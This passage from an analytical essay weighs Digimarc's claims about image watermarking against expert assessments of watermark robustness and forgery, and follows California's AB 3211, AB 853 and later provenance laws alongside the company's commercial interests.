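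In its policy brief, Digimarc describes its watermarks as robust and secure, with an identifier that stays with the content everywhere and produces no false positives. But in June 2024, the technology trade association TechNet and three other industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wrote to California legislators that provenance and watermarking technology was "incredibly unreliable and in many cases easy to break" (TechNet, 2024). Their letter cited University of Maryland researchers who had defeated every watermarking method then available and added fake watermarks to images.

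Fritz reviewed the evidence for the European Commission in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (2026), shortly before work on the Code of Practice began. He judged current watermarks "moderately robust". Good ones survive resizing, ordinary compression and modest cropping, but may not survive heavy editing, and an AI model that redraws the whole picture can remove them. Fritz finds it hard to imagine a watermark that could fully withstand redrawing.

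Much of the recent research concerns watermarks that an AI system adds while it generates a picture. Fritz compares several designs:

- *Stable Signature* retrains part of an image generator so that every picture it produces contains the same hidden signature. Methods of this type often reduce image quality and resist redrawing poorly.
- *Tree-Ring* hides a pattern in the random noise from which the generator starts. It withstands some attacks, but a neural network can easily learn the pattern.
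- *The PRC watermark* also works on the starting noise, but it varies the pattern from one picture to the next, so that nobody without the secret key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones.

None of these designs could mark the photograph of the flooded street, because no generator made it. Digimarc's plan to mark human-made content needs a watermark that software can add to a finished picture, so progress on the newer designs does little to support that part of its case.

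Fritz partly supports the claim about false positives. He says a well-designed detector should almost never find a watermark in an unmarked picture by accident, though he still calls the results probabilistic. However, researchers without the secret key have forged images that detectors wrongly accept as marked, and other detectors also accepted some of these forgeries.

A forger may not need to imitate the mark. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) warns that an AI system can return a real photograph unaltered except for a watermark. The detector would then correctly read a genuine mark, and any manifest from the AI company would have a valid signature. Digimarc's claim would still hold in its narrow sense, but a reader shown a photograph of a real flood would think the flood was fake.

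"Moderately robust" is an expert's judgement, because Fritz gives no success rates for removing or forging any company's watermark. He explains that the field has no common benchmark, most of the work is academic, and almost nobody has experience of attacks on widely used watermarks.

Neither Fritz nor NIST tested Digimarc's watermark. When Fritz consulted on a draft, someone pointed out that an industry had worked on watermarking for more than 25 years. He replied that the industry's products, "to the current understanding", lack the required robustness, but added that there are no larger studies that include them and that nobody can determine exactly how useful they are. He doesn't name Digimarc, although the description fits it. His verdict is harsh given how little evidence there is, but Digimarc makes the stronger claim and is in a better position to supply the evidence. Its record with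 banknotes doesn't provide that evidence, because copying a banknote on ordinary equipment is a different problem from removing a mark from a digital file with AI tools.

An independent laboratory could settle much of the question. Fritz proposes measuring how often a detector still finds the mark after JPEG compression at quality settings of 75 and 50, after a crop to 80% of the picture, and after blurring and resizing. The laboratory would then test whether the mark survives when AI redraws the picture, and count how often forged pictures fool the detector. It would also have to specify what the attacker knows. For Digimarc, the most relevant attacker is one who has a working detector, because McCormack wanted to put a detector on every phone.

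Fritz largely agrees with Digimarc on combining watermarks with signed manifests, and he recommends both for AI-generated images and video. However, he treats the manifest as the main evidence and the watermark as the backup, which is closer to Guinard and Rodriguez's account than to McCormack's.

Combining watermarks with C2PA manifests protects better against lost records than against false ones. Fritz notes that C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify a manifest's claims, so a signed manifest can contain false information, and that the standard tolerates expired and revoked certificates. He also says that the more editing a watermark can survive, the harder it is to make unforgeable. Digimarc needs a watermark that survives such changes to recover manifests from compressed pictures. Fritz suggests using a strict watermark for secure verification and a more flexible one for general detection.

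### Marking real content on every device

McCormack wanted devices to add marks to real as well as synthetic content, and to read them. California's AB 3211, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, came closer to this than Biden's order or the EU's rules did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) describes what the 10 June 2024 version of the bill would have required.

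| Who | Main duties | Original start |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Put an imperceptible watermark, as hard to remove as current techniques allow, into synthetic content; offer a free decoder; have outside experts help test for removal and forgery before release and every year | 1 February 2025 |
| Online platforms with at least a million Californian users | Label content as synthetic, partly synthetic, real or of unknown origin; look for AI content that has lost its watermark or never had one; let users sign real content | 1 March 2025 |
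| Makers of recording devices | Give users the option to watermark what they record; where feasible, update older devices to add and read watermarks | 1 January 2026 |

The bill avoided the main problem with McCormack's plan, which did not explain how a phone would recognise synthetic content. It made AI companies, which know what their systems have generated, responsible for marking that content, and made device makers responsible only for recordings.

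Digimarc testified for the bill twice. In April, McCormack (2024), in *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack*, told the Assembly's judiciary committee that the necessary tools had been in use for years on a massive scale. In June, Sickles (2024), the company's chief product officer, told the Senate's judiciary committee in *Statement from Digimarc CPO Ken Sickles* that the device provisions were "both thoughtful and essential". He warned that misinformation would grow by an order of magnitude without marks on both AI and human content, but he gave no evidence for that figure in his statement.

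McCormack also told the Assembly that companies could comply in "months, not years". In 2023 he had said "weeks", but that estimate was for making the technology available to billions of devices once manufacturers agreed, not for complying with a whole bill. Weeks may be realistic for delivering the code, since software updates reach phones quickly, but the estimate leaves out the time manufacturers would need to choose a standard, test it on many models, design privacy settings and agree on who runs the databases. Wicks's bill gave device makers until 2026, and in June 2024 she agreed to postpone all its main duties to July 2026 so that the technology could advance.

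TechNet accepted the aim of building trust in online content but opposed almost everything else in the bill. Its coalition wanted California to wait for the federal standards work that Biden had ordered. It considered text watermarking nearly impossible and objected to making platforms identify content from other companies' AI systems. It also argued that people could not prove they had made something without giving up personal information, and that labels on everything would teach viewers to ignore them. It saw no justification for the penalty of up to $1 million or 5% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected to the bill's breadth and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, wanted it to focus on particularly harmful content and use more technology-neutral language.

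Some of these objections are weaker now. Trump revoked the order that the federal work depended on, and that work has not produced a federal watermarking standard. Text watermarks are now in commercial use. Wicks accepted the complaint about fines and agreed to limit them to $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent ones. The privacy objection is harder to dismiss. The bill excluded personal information from device watermarks by default, but a watermark without it can prove only that some camera took the picture. A photographer who wants credit must therefore give up some anonymity.

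Digimarc and TechNet largely agree about bad actors but draw different conclusions. TechNet wrote that provenance tools help people who act in good faith but do little to stop those who don't, and concluded that the law should demand less. McCormack agreed that deceivers would avoid marked tools, but concluded that honest people should be able to mark their own work. McCormack's inference seems to me the better one as an argument for making marks available, but it doesn't show that the marks must be watermarks or that every device must have them.

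The Assembly had passed an earlier version of AB 3211 by 62 votes to none. After further amendments, OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft endorsed the bill in August 2024, but the legislative session ended without a final vote. The bill's failure therefore doesn't show that legislators rejected marks on real content.

A Maastricht University study of 50 image generators found that only a minority marked their output adequately, which supports McCormack's doubts about relying on AI companies. But the researchers did the study before Article 50 applied. Repeating it now would show how many more generators mark their output adequately under the new duties, and how many still don't because their developers ignore the law.

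Fritz also supports authenticating real content. He suggests that cameras sign photographs when they take them, which would give viewers a baseline and make them less likely to mistake real pictures for AI output. If most real content had a signature, a missing one would become a warning sign. This would disadvantage people who have old phones or good reasons to remove identifying data. Fritz warns that viewers may read a mark, or its absence, as a judgement on whether the content is true.

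California returned to the idea with AB 853, also by Wicks, which became law in October 2025. According to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), it was meant, together with an earlier law on AI companies, to allow "large-scale classification of content as either authentic or artificial". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to embed hidden information about the device and the time of recording by default, as far as this is technically feasible and recognised standards allow. AB 3211 would have required only an option to embed such information. TechNet (2025) still called the device requirement "commercially impractical", especially for equipment sold to businesses.

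California has accepted McCormack's principle that real content needs marks too, but not his timetable. He testified that companies could comply within months, but the requirement for devices will begin almost four years after his testimony and will not cover the phones people already own. Once it applies, researchers can find out how many owners leave the feature on, how often the information reaches viewers, and whether viewers who see it judge pictures more accurately. The last question matters most, and neither Digimarc nor TechNet gave the legislature any evidence on it.

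### Digimarc's commercial interest

In January 2024, between McCormack's Senate paper and his testimony in California, Digimarc offered device makers free watermarking tools. The offer counters one suspicion, that the company wanted the law to force manufacturers to buy its software. But free tools can also establish Digimarc's format as a standard. If phones everywhere could read its watermark, publishers and AI companies would have a reason to pay for marks in that format and for the databases behind them.

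A standard on McCormack's terms, which excluded open-source watermarks, would be worth even more to Digimarc. Few companies could have met it in 2024, and Digimarc held hundreds of patents in the field. A hypothetical royalty of one cent on each of a billion devices would bring in $10 million, about 30% of the company's 2025 revenue. Digimarc is not known to have proposed such a royalty, but it would gain more than almost anyone else if policymakers followed its advice.

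The bill's opponents and some of its later supporters also had commercial interests. TechNet, which opposed the bill, represented companies that would have had to pay for compliance and risked fines. Among the later supporters, Adobe was already promoting Content Credentials, and Microsoft has its own watermarks.

An investor asked McCormack about AB 853 on an earnings call on 30 October 2025, two weeks after it became law. In the transcript in MarketBeat's *Digimarc Q3 2025 Earnings Report* (2025), he calls the law a step in the right direction that "doesn't go anywhere near far enough", and says AB 3211 would have addressed all his concerns. He repeats that trust depends on letting people mark their own work as authentic. But he says provenance and authenticity are not a current focus for Digimarc, partly because "good enough" products may satisfy that market for now. He also says regulations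 "are not quick catalysts for revenue", though he thinks they might bring in the last 10% or 20% of a market. The company had chosen instead to use its digital watermarks for leak detection, internal compliance, piracy prevention and royalty monitoring.

Digimarc could not afford to wait for legislators. Its quarterly revenue had fallen 19% in a year, and its cash and securities had fallen from $28.7 million to $12.6 million in nine months (Digimarc, 2025). McCormack also had reason to assure investors that he was pursuing customers who would pay soon.

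His answer is some evidence that he believed the argument, because he repeated what he had said in 2023 when he expected little money from it. It is weaker evidence of his motives in 2023 and 2024, when Digimarc was lobbying in Washington and testifying in Sacramento and may have expected faster results. The company also did not stay out of the market for long. By June 2026 it was advertising a "provenance and verification platform" for AI agents, and in September it was offering to help businesses comply with the EU AI Act.

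McCormack also told the investor that AB 853 "did not have digital watermarking language in it" and that the law was about metadata. The first statement is literally correct, since the word "watermark" appears in neither AB 853 nor SB 942, the 2024 law on AI companies that AB 853 amended. The second is misleading, because both laws defined provenance data as data "embedded into digital content" or included in its metadata, and a watermark is embedded data.

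SB 942 came especially close to describing a watermark. According to the text in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* (2024), AI companies with more than a million monthly users had to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that was "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Ordinary metadata hardly fits that wording. The disclosure had to include a unique identifier and could supply the required information through a link to a permanent website. Digimarc's usual design could have met these requirements with little change.

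McCormack had a better case on cameras and phones. AB 853 doesn't require their hidden information to be difficult to remove, so a manufacturer could presumably comply with signed metadata alone. He objected that websites would keep stripping metadata until someone rebuilt the internet. But he didn't mention that, from January 2027, AB 853 bans large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data that follows recognised standards, where technically feasible. The ban won't help with screenshots or smaller sites, where a watermark would still be useful.

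California has since changed its rules for AI companies. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, which took effect when it was enacted on 30 September 2026, removed the threshold of a million users. The text published by CalMatters (2026) still requires a durable hidden disclosure, and it now defines provenance data by its compatibility with recognised standards, without prescribing watermarks. TechNet, which had opposed AB 3211, offered to support SB 1000 if legislators amended it further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes TechNet's praise for prioritising hidden disclosures over visible labels.

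Digimarc's motives matter less if the law lets any vendor whose watermark meets the standard compete. If the company asks again for a watermarking mandate, legislators could ask it in return to promise free licenses for the necessary patents and to accept a performance test that is open to open-source watermarks.
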